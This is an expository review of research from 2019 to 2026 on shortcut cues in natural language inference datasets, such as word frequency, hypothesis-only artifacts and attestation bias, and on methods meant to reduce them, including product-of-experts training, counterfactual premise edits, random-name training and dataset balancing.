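A model that only compared frequencies would get every adversarial item wrong. All three models did much better than chance on these items, so they must have used other information too. With the original names, the frequency gaps of about 10 points are far smaller than the attestation gaps of 48 to 74 points. But the frequency gaps are easier to interpret because both orders of a pair always fall into the same group. Each group is therefore still half entailments, and a model gains nothing by finding a pair believable in both orders.

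### Training on entailment-graph data

In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (May 2025), Liang Cheng, Zhaowei Wang and Mark Steedman looked for the same pattern in training datasets. They calculated the average frequency, on an arbitrary scale, of the verbs in each dataset's premises and hypotheses. One dataset consists of pairs generated from an entailment graph.

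| Dataset | Entailed: premise | Entailed: hypothesis | Not entailed: premise | Not entailed: hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment-graph data | 36.1 | 209.1 | 109.4 | 32.8 |
| Levy/Holt | 10.0 | 24.3 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| RTE | 60.9 | 62.2 | 73.0 | 60.1 |
| MultiNLI | 69.3 | 72.7 | 69.1 | 65.8 |

In all four datasets, verbs in the hypothesis are on average more common than those in the premise when the label is "entailed" and less common when it isn't. But for entailed items, the difference is only 2% in RTE and 5% in MultiNLI. The paper gives no significance tests, and a few very common verbs could shift an average by that much.

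The pattern is by far the strongest in the entailment-graph data, which Cheng and colleagues had described two months earlier as free of the artifacts found in human-made datasets. A strong link with frequency is expected in this data because a program chose its entailments using a score closely related to Cover, although the data may well be free of annotators' habits.

Cheng, Wang and Steedman then split Levy/Holt by frequency and tested four models before and after training on the entailment-graph data. These scores are ordinary AUC, for which chance is 50%:

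| Model | Consistent: before | Consistent: after | Adversarial: before | Adversarial: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0% | 85.2% | 61.7% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.5% | 80.8% | 65.0% | 62.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3% | 83.6% | 57.2% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.3% | 85.3% | 70.6% | 69.7% |

The three smaller models improved by 7 to 18 points on the consistent items and hardly changed on the adversarial ones. In the March paper, the same kind of training had raised Llama-3-8B's score on the whole directional subset from 66.9% to 73.7%. The split scores suggest that nearly all of that gain came from items where frequency gives the right answer, not from a general improvement at inference.

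The models probably learned more than the frequency cue, though. If training had only made them rely on frequency more, their adversarial scores should have fallen, and they mostly didn't. The models may have become both better at judging entailment and more reliant on frequency, with the two effects canceling out on the adversarial items.

Wrong labels could also be lowering the adversarial scores. If annotators get the direction of a consistent pair backwards, it ends up in the adversarial group. McKenna and colleagues count 486 consistent pairs and 110 adversarial ones. If the annotators had reversed 2% of all these pairs, about 10 of the 110 adversarial pairs would have the wrong label, compared with about 2 of the 486 consistent ones. No one seems to have rechecked the adversarial labels.

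The models' errors give further evidence that training increased the role of frequency. In the true entailments that Llama-3-8B missed before training, verbs were slightly more common in the hypothesis than in the premise, by 7 points on the paper's scale. In those it missed after training, verbs were much more common in the premise, by 46 points. The evidence from before training is less consistent, because the true entailments that the DeepSeek model identified and those it missed had almost the same frequency difference (46 and 44 points), so frequency doesn't explain which ones it missed.

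Training on RTE or MultiNLI also widened the gap between the two groups, but only by making the models worse. Llama-3-8B's adversarial score fell from 61.7% to 57.5% after training on RTE and to 58.9% after training on MultiNLI, while its consistent score stayed the same or fell slightly. Cheng, Wang and Steedman conclude that the models learned the frequency pattern from these datasets, but this is hard to reconcile with how faint the pattern is there. The training may instead have weakened the models' other ways of judging Levy/Holt items, giving frequency more influence.

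### Artifact or evidence of generality?

McKenna and colleagues regard the link between word frequency and entailment as an artifact, so in their view a model that answers correctly because "contains" is a common word hasn't made the intended inference.

Cheng, Wang and Steedman see word frequency as a proxy for generality. In the WordNet verb pairs they examined, where one verb is more general than the other, such as "talk" and "whisper", the general verbs had an average frequency of 12.2 and the specific ones 4.1. Specific verbs entail more general ones, as whispering to someone entails talking to them, so a model that learns to infer common predicates from rare ones will often be right for a reason connected with meaning.

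The averages don't show how often the general verb is the more common one, and *HyperLex*'s 64% suggests there are many exceptions. Still, the link between frequency and generality clearly exists outside Levy/Holt, and someone who had never seen either verb would do well to guess that the more common one is more general. But better evidence is available. On the same 121 verb pairs, another method picked the general verb up to 85% of the time by looking at how informative each word's typical contexts are. A language model could therefore learn a good deal about generality from text without relying on frequency.

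Both views can be partly right. Frequency can suggest which of two predicates is more general, but not whether they are related. Knowing which is more general is enough to answer correctly on the directional subset but not in the random-premise test, where the models still gave more false "entailed" answers when the premise was rarer. Those answers are wrong whether the models were responding to frequency or to generality.

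It is still unclear how models choose the direction of entailment when the predicates are related. Their predictions might reflect the fact that "contains" makes a weaker claim than "consists chiefly of", or just a bias toward the more common phrase. Three kinds of test could help distinguish these explanations.

The simplest test would use the 592 tied items that McKenna and colleagues set aside. Frequency gives almost no help on these, so a model that depends on it should do little better than chance, while a model that recognizes generality should do about as well as on the rest. This test would require no new data, but neither paper reports scores for the tied items.

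Researchers could also test more pairs in which the general word is the rarer one, such as "cat" and "mammal". Bott and colleagues sorted their noun pairs by the difference in frequency and divided them into ten equal groups. The frequency rule was almost perfect in the first seven groups and mostly wrong in the last two. A model that uses meaning to determine which word is more general shouldn't show such a large drop in accuracy. The adversarial half of Levy/Holt is a small, rough version of this test, and the models' above-chance scores on it suggest that they use at least some information about direction beyond frequency.

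The most direct test would change word frequency but not meaning, for example by replacing "used in" with "utilized in". If a model's answer changes, generality can't be the reason. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) uses this kind of design for grammar, with sentence pairs whose words range from common to rare. It tests open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters. No one appears to have built an equivalent for entailment, or to have repeated either frequency experiment on the leading models of 2026.

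*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024), a related study of single words, found only weak correlations between word frequency and models' scores, with medians below 0.30, and concluded that the frequency of single words is unlikely to be decisive. But its symmetry test used only the size of the frequency difference between two words and ignored which word was more common, which is what matters for the direction of entailment.

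*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on three models' internal representations to identify how two words are related, then tested direction by reversing the words, so that "animal" and "dog" became "dog" and "animal". For pairs that run from the specific word to the general one, the classifiers' scores fell by 0.24 to 0.29. The paper concludes that the models don't represent the two directions equally well. If that also holds for predicates, it might explain why a model would rely on word frequency instead.

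## 2019–2026: Attempts to stop models using the cues

One way to stop a model from learning a cue is to delete the training items that contain it. He, Zha and Wang (2019) tried this on SNLI in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. They removed every training item that a hypothesis-only model labeled correctly, then trained BERT on the rest. The model scored 71.2% on the ordinary test, compared with 90.8% when trained on everything. The deletion probably removed well over half of the data, and in the remaining items, the cues tended to point to the wrong label.

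### Product-of-experts training

Three teams published versions of a gentler method in 2019: He and colleagues, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. Product-of-experts training keeps every item but makes the easily guessed ones count for less. The basic version has four steps:

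1. Train a model to predict the label from the hypothesis alone.
2. For each training item, multiply the main model's probability for each label by the hypothesis-only model's probability, then rescale the three products so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the main model, but not the hypothesis-only model, to bring this combined prediction closer to the correct label.
4. After training, discard the hypothesis-only model and use the main model alone.

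With M for the main model's probabilities and H for the hypothesis-only model's:

combined(label) = M(label) × H(label) / (sum of M × H over all three labels)

Suppose the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping" and the correct label is "contradiction". From the word "sleeping", the hypothesis-only model gives contradiction 90% and the other two labels 5% each. The main model has learned nothing yet and gives each label one third. The combined probability of contradiction is

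(1/3 × 0.90) / (1/3 × 0.90 + 1/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.05) = 0.90

Training raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to the probability still missing from that label. In ordinary training, 0.67 is missing. Here only 0.10 is, so this item teaches the main model about a seventh as much as it otherwise would. The table compares it with two other invented items:

| Item | Hypothesis-only probability of the correct label | Correction in ordinary training | Correction with the product |
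|---|---|---|---|
| "Sleeping", contradiction | 90% | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Hypothesis gives nothing away | 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "Sleeping", entailment | 5% | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The last item might have the premise "A man naps on a couch". The main model has to rate entailment 18 times as likely as contradiction to make the two equal in the combined prediction, and it can do that reliably only by using the premise.

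He et al. show that the method's correction shrinks to zero as the hypothesis-only model approaches certainty about the correct label. The main model therefore has less to learn from overall, and it learns less from the sound inferences among the easily guessed items.

#### Results on SNLI and on an artificial cue

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested the method on SNLI's hard subset, the items that fastText gets wrong when given only the hypothesis. InferSent is an older and weaker network than BERT. The last column is calculated from the other two, given that about 67% of the test items are easy.

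| Model and training | Full test | Hard items | Easy items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 90.5% | 80.5% | about 95% |
| BERT, product of experts | 90.1% | 82.2% | about 94% |
| InferSent, ordinary | 84.2% | 68.9% | about 92% |
| InferSent, product of experts | 80.4% | 73.7% | about 84% |

BERT lost very little on the full test but gained only 1.6 points on the hard items. InferSent gained more on the hard items but lost more on the full test. Both models gained on hard items and lost on easy ones, as we would expect if they merely relied less on the hypothesis. The scores don't show that either model got better at inference. A model can also gain on the hard items by avoiding the label the cue suggests, since that label is always wrong there.

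Clark and colleagues ran a more controlled test by adding their own cue to MultiNLI. They put a symbol at the start of every hypothesis, and in training it matched the label 80% of the time. On test items with random symbols, an ordinarily trained model scored 69.4% and one trained with the product scored 76.3%. A model trained on random symbols, which had no cue to learn, scored 78.9%, so the product recovered 6.9 of the 9.5 points lost to the cue. On test items where the symbol still matched the label 80% of the time, the product lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 81.3%.

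The product can also overcorrect. In another version of the experiment, a second symbol indicated when the first was random. The main model then gave the label matching the random symbol an average probability of 22.5%, when it should have been about 33%. It had learned to cancel out the cue model's expected mistake. Clark and colleagues fixed this by letting the main model learn how heavily to weight the cue model on each item, which raised the average to 34.5%.

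#### One cue at a time

The method addresses only the cue that the researchers build into the first model. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI with a hypothesis-only first model, BERT scored 60.4% on HANS, the test of word-overlap rules, compared with 61.9% after ordinary training. When the first model was based on overlap instead, the score rose to 66.3%. Clark and colleagues got a similar gain, from 62.4% to 67.9%, but lost 1.3 points on MultiNLI.

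By contrast, He et al. found that training against a hypothesis-only model raised BERT's F1 score on HANS's non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs from 7.8% to 79.8%. Chance may explain much of the disagreement, since copies of BERT trained in the same way can score very differently on these pairs.

#### The April 2026 replication

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) tested the method on SNLI with ELECTRA-Small, a network with 14 million parameters. With product-of-experts training, accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, while the share of items on which the main model agreed with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%.

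Despite the title, Mathew's method doesn't multiply probabilities. It gives each item a weight that falls as the hypothesis-only model becomes more confident:

weight = 1 / (confidence^1.5 + a small constant)

Confidence here is the highest probability given to any label, whether or not that label is correct. An entailed hypothesis containing "sleeping" therefore counts for less, whereas in true product-of-experts training it counts for more. Examples like this, where the cue points to the wrong label, are the best evidence against the cue, so giving them less weight probably weakens the method.

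The agreement figures are also hard to interpret. A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as the hypothesis-only model was right, but Mathew gives two figures for that model's accuracy, 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in a table. The higher figure can't be correct for the same test items, because a main model that is wrong on only 10.9% of them would have to agree with the hypothesis-only model on at least 46.8%, which is more than Mathew reports. If 45.8% is correct, the weighting reduced agreement to about the level of a perfect model, which is encouraging.

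Mathew didn't test the model on the hard subset. On 150 SNLI items with negation and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six items. The comparison of weighting strengths is a simulation, so it isn't evidence that 1.5 is the best exponent.

### Editing the premise

Researchers can also weaken a cue in the hypothesis by changing the data. If they edit the premise so that the same hypothesis takes a different label, the words in the hypothesis stop predicting the answer. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to edit premises this way in a sample of SNLI. One premise, "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair", entails the hypothesis "There is an elderly woman in a crowd". A worker changed "woman" to "person" in the premise, which made the pair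 neutral. Workers also edited hypotheses while keeping the premise fixed.

BERT trained on all of SNLI scored 90.4% on the original items and 54.3% on those with edited premises. The second score is lower partly because each hypothesis appears in the edited set only with the two labels it didn't originally have, so its cues usually point to the wrong label. A hypothesis-only model scored 15.4% on the edited set, far below chance.

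The team then compared two training sets of about 8,300 pairs each:

| Training set | BERT, original items | BERT, edited premises | Hypothesis-only model, original items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 60.2% |
| Original and edited pairs | 73.5% | 64.6% | 44.0% |

The edited data made the hypothesis much less informative and cost BERT about four points on ordinary items.

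Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, checked whether the benefit extended to other data. RoBERTa trained on the edited set did no better on MultiNLI than when trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. It did worse on a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, a negation that doesn't change the label. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. They also found that, although editing removes some cues, it gives a model less varied language to learn from. The edited set had only about 70% as many distinct two-, three- and four-word phrases as an ordinary set of the same size, because each edit repeats most of an existing sentence.

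#### Language models as editors

Kaushik and colleagues paid workers 65 cents per edit, and each edit took about four minutes. In December 2025, Román Jaimes used GPT-5 mini instead of human workers to edit premises. He chose SNLI items containing the word pairs that most strongly predicted a label, such as "nobody is", and asked for the smallest change to the premise that would change the label while the hypothesis stayed the same. One hypothesis was "A tall human standing". The premise mentioned a man but not his height, so the pair was neutral, and adding "tall" to the premise made it an entailment. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged each edit, and he kept only those that both models accepted.

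The test set has 468 original premise-hypothesis pairs and an edited version of each, 936 in total. The main measure is consistency, the share of originals for which a model labels both versions correctly. A hypothesis-only model must score 0%, because it gives both versions the same label.

Román Jaimes took an ELECTRA-Small model already trained on SNLI and trained it further on 14,631 originals and their edited versions. In a second experiment, he added an equal number of SNLI pairs, drawing a new random sample for each of three passes through the data.

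| Further training | Ordinary SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on the 936 pairs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Originals and edited versions | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Same, with random SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary pairs therefore cut the cost on ordinary items from 5.3 points to 1.0 without reducing the gain in consistency.

This test set neutralizes the hypothesis cue better than Kaushik and colleagues' edited premises do, because it includes both versions of each item. But GPT-5 mini edited the premises for both training and testing, so ELECTRA may have learned patterns in those edits. One obvious pattern is that no edited item is neutral, because the procedure swapped entailments and contradictions and split neutral items between those two labels. A model that could recognize an edited premise could therefore rule out the neutral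 label.

Román Jaimes told the judges to assume that anything missing from the premise was absent from the scene, an unusual standard that would turn many of SNLI's neutral pairs into contradictions. Testing on human-edited pairs, or on SNLI's hard subset, would show whether the gain carries over.

### Training on entailments with random names

In March 2025, Cheng and colleagues addressed attestation bias, a model's tendency to accept a hypothesis because it matches a memorized fact. Editing premises doesn't specifically target this bias. To create training data, they took 5,500 entailed and 5,500 non-entailed predicate pairs from an entailment graph learned from news, then filled in random names of the right types. One training item has the premise "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" and the hypothesis "Steve Jobs died in London". The entailment holds although both sentences are false,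 so recalling how Jobs died doesn't help.

The team repeated its random-premise test on Levy/Holt after training. The gap in the table shows, in percentage points, how much more often a model answered "entailed" when it rated the hypothesis as true than when it did not. The remaining columns give ordinary AUC.

| Model | Gap with random premises | Levy/Holt, original names | Levy/Holt, common names | SNLI |
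|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 → 7.6 | 69.3% → 71.5% | 61.0% → 68.9% | 85.1% → 85.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 → 13.0 | 69.8% → 72.8% | 60.0% → 72.3% | 85.5% → 85.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 → 6.0 | 66.9% → 73.7% | 59.1% → 71.0% | 87.5% → 86.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 → 8.3 | 77.4% → 77.5% | 69.6% → 76.7% | 90.0% → 89.9% |

The common-name version is nearly free of the cue, since replacing the names left only 0.89% of the hypotheses attested. All four models improved on it by 7 to 12 points, to within 3 points of their scores with the original names. Their scores on ordinary SNLI items fell by at most 0.9 points. By comparison, adding step-by-step explanations to the prompt's examples reduced the gap by 3 to 11 points but lowered every model's score on Levy/Holt.

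Training reduced the bias but didn't remove it. With random premises, the trained models still answered "entailed" for 40% to 51% of the hypotheses they already classed as true, down from 63% to 72%, although these rates depend on the cut-off for that answer. Increasing the training set from 11,000 to 18,000 items narrowed Llama-3-70B's gap further, to 5.8 points.

To check that the models were learning from the entailments and not just from the format, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the predicates, which produced items such as "If Steve Jobs was assassinated in London, then Steve Jobs was born in London". Training on these reduced the scores on Levy/Holt to between 51% and 56%, close to chance, so the correct pairings mattered. Cheng and colleagues didn't compare these results with training on the same pairs with their original names, so it's unclear how much the random names contributed.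 They also didn't measure reliance on word frequency here, but a later paper, *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found signs that training on entailment-graph data increases it.

### Changing the questions instead of the model

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) replaces the names so that the premise is true, without changing the model or its bias. If the premise entails the hypothesis, the hypothesis must then also be true, so a model that answers from memory will be right.

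A model that recalls Google's purchase of YouTube wrongly accepts the inference from "Google owns YouTube" to "Google bought YouTube". With Toyota and Lexus as the names, the premise is still true and the hypothesis is false, because Toyota created Lexus itself. The same reliance on memory now gives the correct answer. A single substitution could still mislead, as Disney and Pixar would, so the method uses several:

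1. The model identifies the type of each name, such as "company", to preserve the predicate's meaning.
2. It writes about ten versions of the premise that it believes, with different names of those types.
3. It judges the entailment separately with each set of names.
4. A program averages the resulting scores.

The team tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3-70B on the directional subset. A model that answers according to whether it believes the hypothesis would be right on 956 items (the consistent group) and wrong on 828 (the adversarial group). Scores are normalized AUC, where chance is 0%.

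| Model | Names in the question | Consistent items | Adversarial items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Original | 82.0% | 0.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | One new set | 53.7% | 9.0% | 31.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | All new sets, averaged | 56.1% | 10.0% | 35.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | Original | 81.1% | 0.0% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | One new set | 64.0% | 15.7% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | All new sets, averaged | 69.6% | 23.8% | 50.9% |

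Both models improved overall by 12 to 14 points, though they lost 26 and 11 points on the consistent items. The gain on adversarial items is probably larger than reported, because models that follow their beliefs should do worse than chance on those items, and the reported scores seem not to go below zero. Even so, GPT-3.5-Turbo remained close to chance on them.

The method can't distinguish an entailment from an inference that is only usually true. Most presidents were born in the country they lead, so averaging over true examples would favor the inference from "is president of" to "was born in". There is also no test without the attestation cue, because the method works by making that cue more useful.

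The method also takes a lot of compute. For the 1,784 items, Llama-3-70B needed about 100 GPU-hours to write the new premises and another 9 to identify types and answer the questions.

The method changes names but not predicates, so it does not counter word-frequency bias, and it made that bias worse. On items where the rarer predicate entails the more common one, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 20.6% to 40.7%. On items where word frequency suggests the wrong answer, its score fell from 29.4% to 20.8%. Llama-3-70B's score rose from 33.3% to 52.0% on the first group and fell from 47.9% to 42.3% on the second.

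## 2019–2026: What a benchmark score shows when a shortcut exists

Retraining, edited premises and random names weakened the cues, but no method removed all of them. Readers of a benchmark therefore still have to interpret scores that a shortcut may have raised. Suppose one model labels 90% of SNLI's test items correctly, and another gets 70% right from the hypotheses alone. People might draw any of these conclusions:

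1. The dataset contains a cue that predicts the label.
2. The model that scored 90% uses this cue.
3. The model that scored 90% can't make the intended inference.

The 70% figure supports only the conclusion about the dataset. To show that a model uses the cue, researchers have to change either the cue or the correct answer while keeping the other the same, and see how the model's answers change. Showing that a model lacks the ability is harder, because the model has to fail where the cue doesn't help, and researchers have to rule out other causes, such as wrong labels or unfamiliar wording.

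### One cue, two kinds of model

Outside NLI, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the existence of a cue from its use. It examines benchmarks that ask a model which step in an AI agent's log caused the agent to fail. One benchmark has 311 logs from an agent that plays a text game, each with a single inserted error. By accident, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stops at the faulty step. Choosing the last step that contains any reasoning, without reading what it says, is right 99.7% of the time.

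Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning after the error, which moved the cue but not the error. Models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels, which had scored at least 99.7%, lost between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost 4 and 9 points. A classifier that couldn't detect where the reasoning stopped also lost 9 points, so the added text itself explains some, but not most, of the fine-tuned models' drop.

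Before the change, the fine-tuned models had beaten GPT-4.1 by 41 points, so anyone choosing a model by its score would have picked one that relied on an accidental shortcut.

However, at most 8.4% of the fine-tuned models' answers moved to the new last step. Their other wrong answers were other steps after the error. A test that only checked whether answers followed the cue would have missed most of this dependence.

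The claim about ability needs another kind of evidence. BERT's score of zero on the subject-object swaps in HANS showed only what one copy had learned to do, since other copies did much better and extra training fixed the problem.

Success on items where the cue fails is evidence that a model has some other method. Xu and Gao call this residual accuracy, and SNLI's hard subset measures much the same thing. They also give a simple identity for comparing a model with a cue-only predictor:

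model's accuracy − predictor's accuracy = gains − losses

Gains are the share of items that only the model gets right, and losses are the share that only the predictor gets right. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that looked at one turn of the log at a time each found 82 of 163 errors. They shared only 36, so each found 46 that the other missed. Their accuracy was equal, but GPT-4.1 was clearly doing something the classifier couldn't.

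### A weak baseline doesn't prove a dataset clean

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber built two altered versions of SNLI to show that a dataset can contain artifacts even when a hypothesis-only model scores at chance on it.

The first version has three copies of every item, one for each label, with the premise replaced by the name of the label. For example, the hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" appears with the premises "Entailment", "Neutral" and "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only model can't do better than chance, because each hypothesis has all three labels equally often. A model that reads both sentences can score 100% by copying the premise.

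A premise-only model would expose that trick, so the other version splits the answer between the two sentences. The premise gets one code word (A, C or E) and the hypothesis gets another (B, D or F):

| Premise's code word | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

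Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone gives any information about the label, but the two together determine it. If the code words are the whole input, both partial baselines score at chance even though the dataset requires no understanding of language.

Nobody would build such a dataset by accident, so Feng and colleagues looked for a milder case in the real SNLI. They trained a BERT classifier on each hypothesis and only the last noun of its premise.

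| Input | Accuracy on SNLI |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 70.1% |
| Hypothesis and the premise's last noun | 74.6% |
| Both sentences | 88.3% |

The one noun provides about a quarter of the 18 points that the whole premise adds. Feng and colleagues put it another way, as solving 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model gets wrong:

(74.6 − 70.1) / (100 − 70.1) = 15%

In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera". The hypothesis-only model predicted entailment. With the noun added, the model correctly predicted contradiction, probably because children in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras.

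Feng and colleagues count the whole gain as an artifact because the extra noun looks useless to a person. That's convincing for "camera" but less so for their other example, where the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys" and the noun is "train". A person who knew only that the premise ended in "train" might reasonably think of a toy train. Some of the 4.5-point gain may come from ordinary guesses about meaning.

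Their general point holds either way: a partial baseline can miss any cue that needs both sentences, as word overlap does.

### Do models trained on SNLI use the premise?

A model may not take a shortcut even when one is available. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose SNLI test items with strong cues, which either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly, and rewrote each premise by hand so that the same hypothesis took a different label.

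One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise, in which the girl is walking an ox through a lush green field, contradicts it. In the new premise, she sits on an ox carrying her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would repeat its old answer and get the new item wrong.

Srikanth and Rudinger edited 50 items for each of the six possible label changes. One of them did the editing, and the other labeled the results without seeing the intended answer. Their agreement was substantial (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect). A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI pairs then labeled the edited items:

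| Original label | Accuracy when changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. This is strong evidence that the model used the premise, since a model that ignored it would have failed most of these items. A word-counting model that had both sentences scored 16%, which suggests the edits hadn't introduced an easy new word cue, although some of the items were chosen because this model had answered the originals correctly.

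Srikanth and Rudinger describe accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was 42% when a neutral item became an entailment. A model that has learned to associate added details with "neutral" might keep that label even when the premise confirms the detail. This cue may well explain the low accuracy, though with only 50 items it's hard to be sure.

They repeated the experiment on 300 items from a related task, in which a new sentence makes an uncertain hypothesis more or less likely. For instance, learning that a man sitting in a restaurant is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is eating. The baseline here receives only the new sentence. After edits that reversed the answer, a full-input model was right about 75% of the time, compared with 82% on ordinary items and 50% for guessing.

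The "they don't" in the title is broader than this evidence supports. BERT did much worse on the premises that Kaushik's crowd workers edited. The two results come from different models and different edits, so they don't conflict, but they don't justify concluding that models trained on SNLI generally overcome its cues.

#### Random premises

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, used a test that takes fewer resources and works on a much larger scale. They took items that a model had labeled "entailment" or "contradiction" and replaced each premise with one from another item. The new pair should be neutral, so a model that attends to the premise should change its answer.

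Models trained on MultiNLI changed their answers only 46.9% to 81.8% of the time, depending on the model, while models trained on RTE did so at least 97% of the time. Some models trained to answer questions about a passage also passed easily, with over 95%, even though a model could score far above chance on the same datasets using only part of the input. The strength of a cue in the data is therefore a poor guide to how much a trained model depends on it.

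Surprisingly, worked examples reduced the share of MultiNLI items on which GPT-3 changed its answer, from 92.9% with no examples in the prompt to 62.0% with three of each label. Its accuracy on the ordinary items rose at the same time, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the premise. It may have read an unrelated premise and judged that the two sentences couldn't both describe the same situation. SNLI encourages this reading by tying both sentences to one scene. Elazar and colleagues left SNLI out because only 70% of the 50 swapped pairs they checked were neutral. They also checked 50 pairs from MultiNLI and found no such problem.

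A changed answer doesn't prove much about inference either. A model that relied entirely on word overlap would fail HANS but pass this test, because random sentences share few words. When the team added random pairs labeled "neutral" to the training data, one model's rate of changed answers rose from 71.5% to 99.7% while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model may have learned only to spot unrelated sentences.

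Together, these experiments indicate that the models used the premise, but that cues in the hypothesis still influenced many of their answers.

### Should any single word predict the label?

One response to cues that can influence models this much is to build datasets without them. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a strict standard for tests of language understanding, under which no single word should make any label more likely than another. With two labels, half of the items containing "amazing" should be positive and half negative, and the same should hold for every other word.

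They accept that real film reviews containing "amazing" are mostly positive, and that a program that sorts reviews should use this. But a competent reader knows that "amazing" can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They think a test should check whether a system can combine the meanings of words, so it shouldn't give credit for knowing which words usually go with which label.

They also explain why more data won't solve the problem. Suppose a writer thinks of items in a perfectly balanced way but, with probability r, discards an item that has "amazing" and a negative label. The share of the remaining "amazing" items that are positive is

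p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

If the writer discards half of the negative items, the share is 1/1.5, or 67%, however many items the writer produces. Producing more items only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

Gardner and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. With p₀ for the share expected by chance, p for the observed share and n for the number of times the word appears:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

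SNLI has three labels, so the chance rate p₀ is 1/3. The test covered about 28,000 words, and correcting for that many comparisons raises the threshold to a z of about 5. A word that appears 100 times counts as an artifact if at least 57% of its appearances have the same label. For a word that appears 10,000 times, 36% is enough.

This test picks out common words that a ranking by PMI would miss. The strongest cues for "neutral" were "for" and "to", which workers probably used when they invented a purpose. A model trained on SNLI gave the associated label 8 to 15 points more probability for such words than for words with low z. The team measured this by giving the model a single word and leaving the other sentence empty. This input is unusual for a model trained on pairs, and Elazar and colleagues warn that behavior on incomplete inputs may not carry over to complete ones.

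#### The reply: too little balance or too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words isn't enough, and that balancing everything would leave nothing to learn. Their first example is a tiny set of training data:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

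Each word appears once with each label, so the data meets Gardner's standard. A model can still memorize that "very good" is positive and then get "not very good" wrong. To prevent this, the dataset's builders would also have to balance pairs of words, then groups of three, and so on.

But the label has to depend on something, and in the table it depends on the pair of words. If the builders balanced the pairs too, "very good" would be positive half the time and negative the other half, and no model could learn anything from the data. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the misleading cues and keep the useful ones.

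The directional subset of Levy/Holt supports their first argument. Holt's pairing balances every word across the two labels, so the subset meets the single-word standard, but a model can still predict many of the labels from the hypotheses alone.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also think full balance would be undesirable. People leave most of what they mean unstated, and readers fill the gaps with defaults, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift or that elephants are usually taller than zebras. A model trained on data that made these facts useless would have no defaults to use when the text doesn't settle a question. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather give models more context, let them decline to answer or ask for clarification, and rely less on fine-tuning with large datasets.

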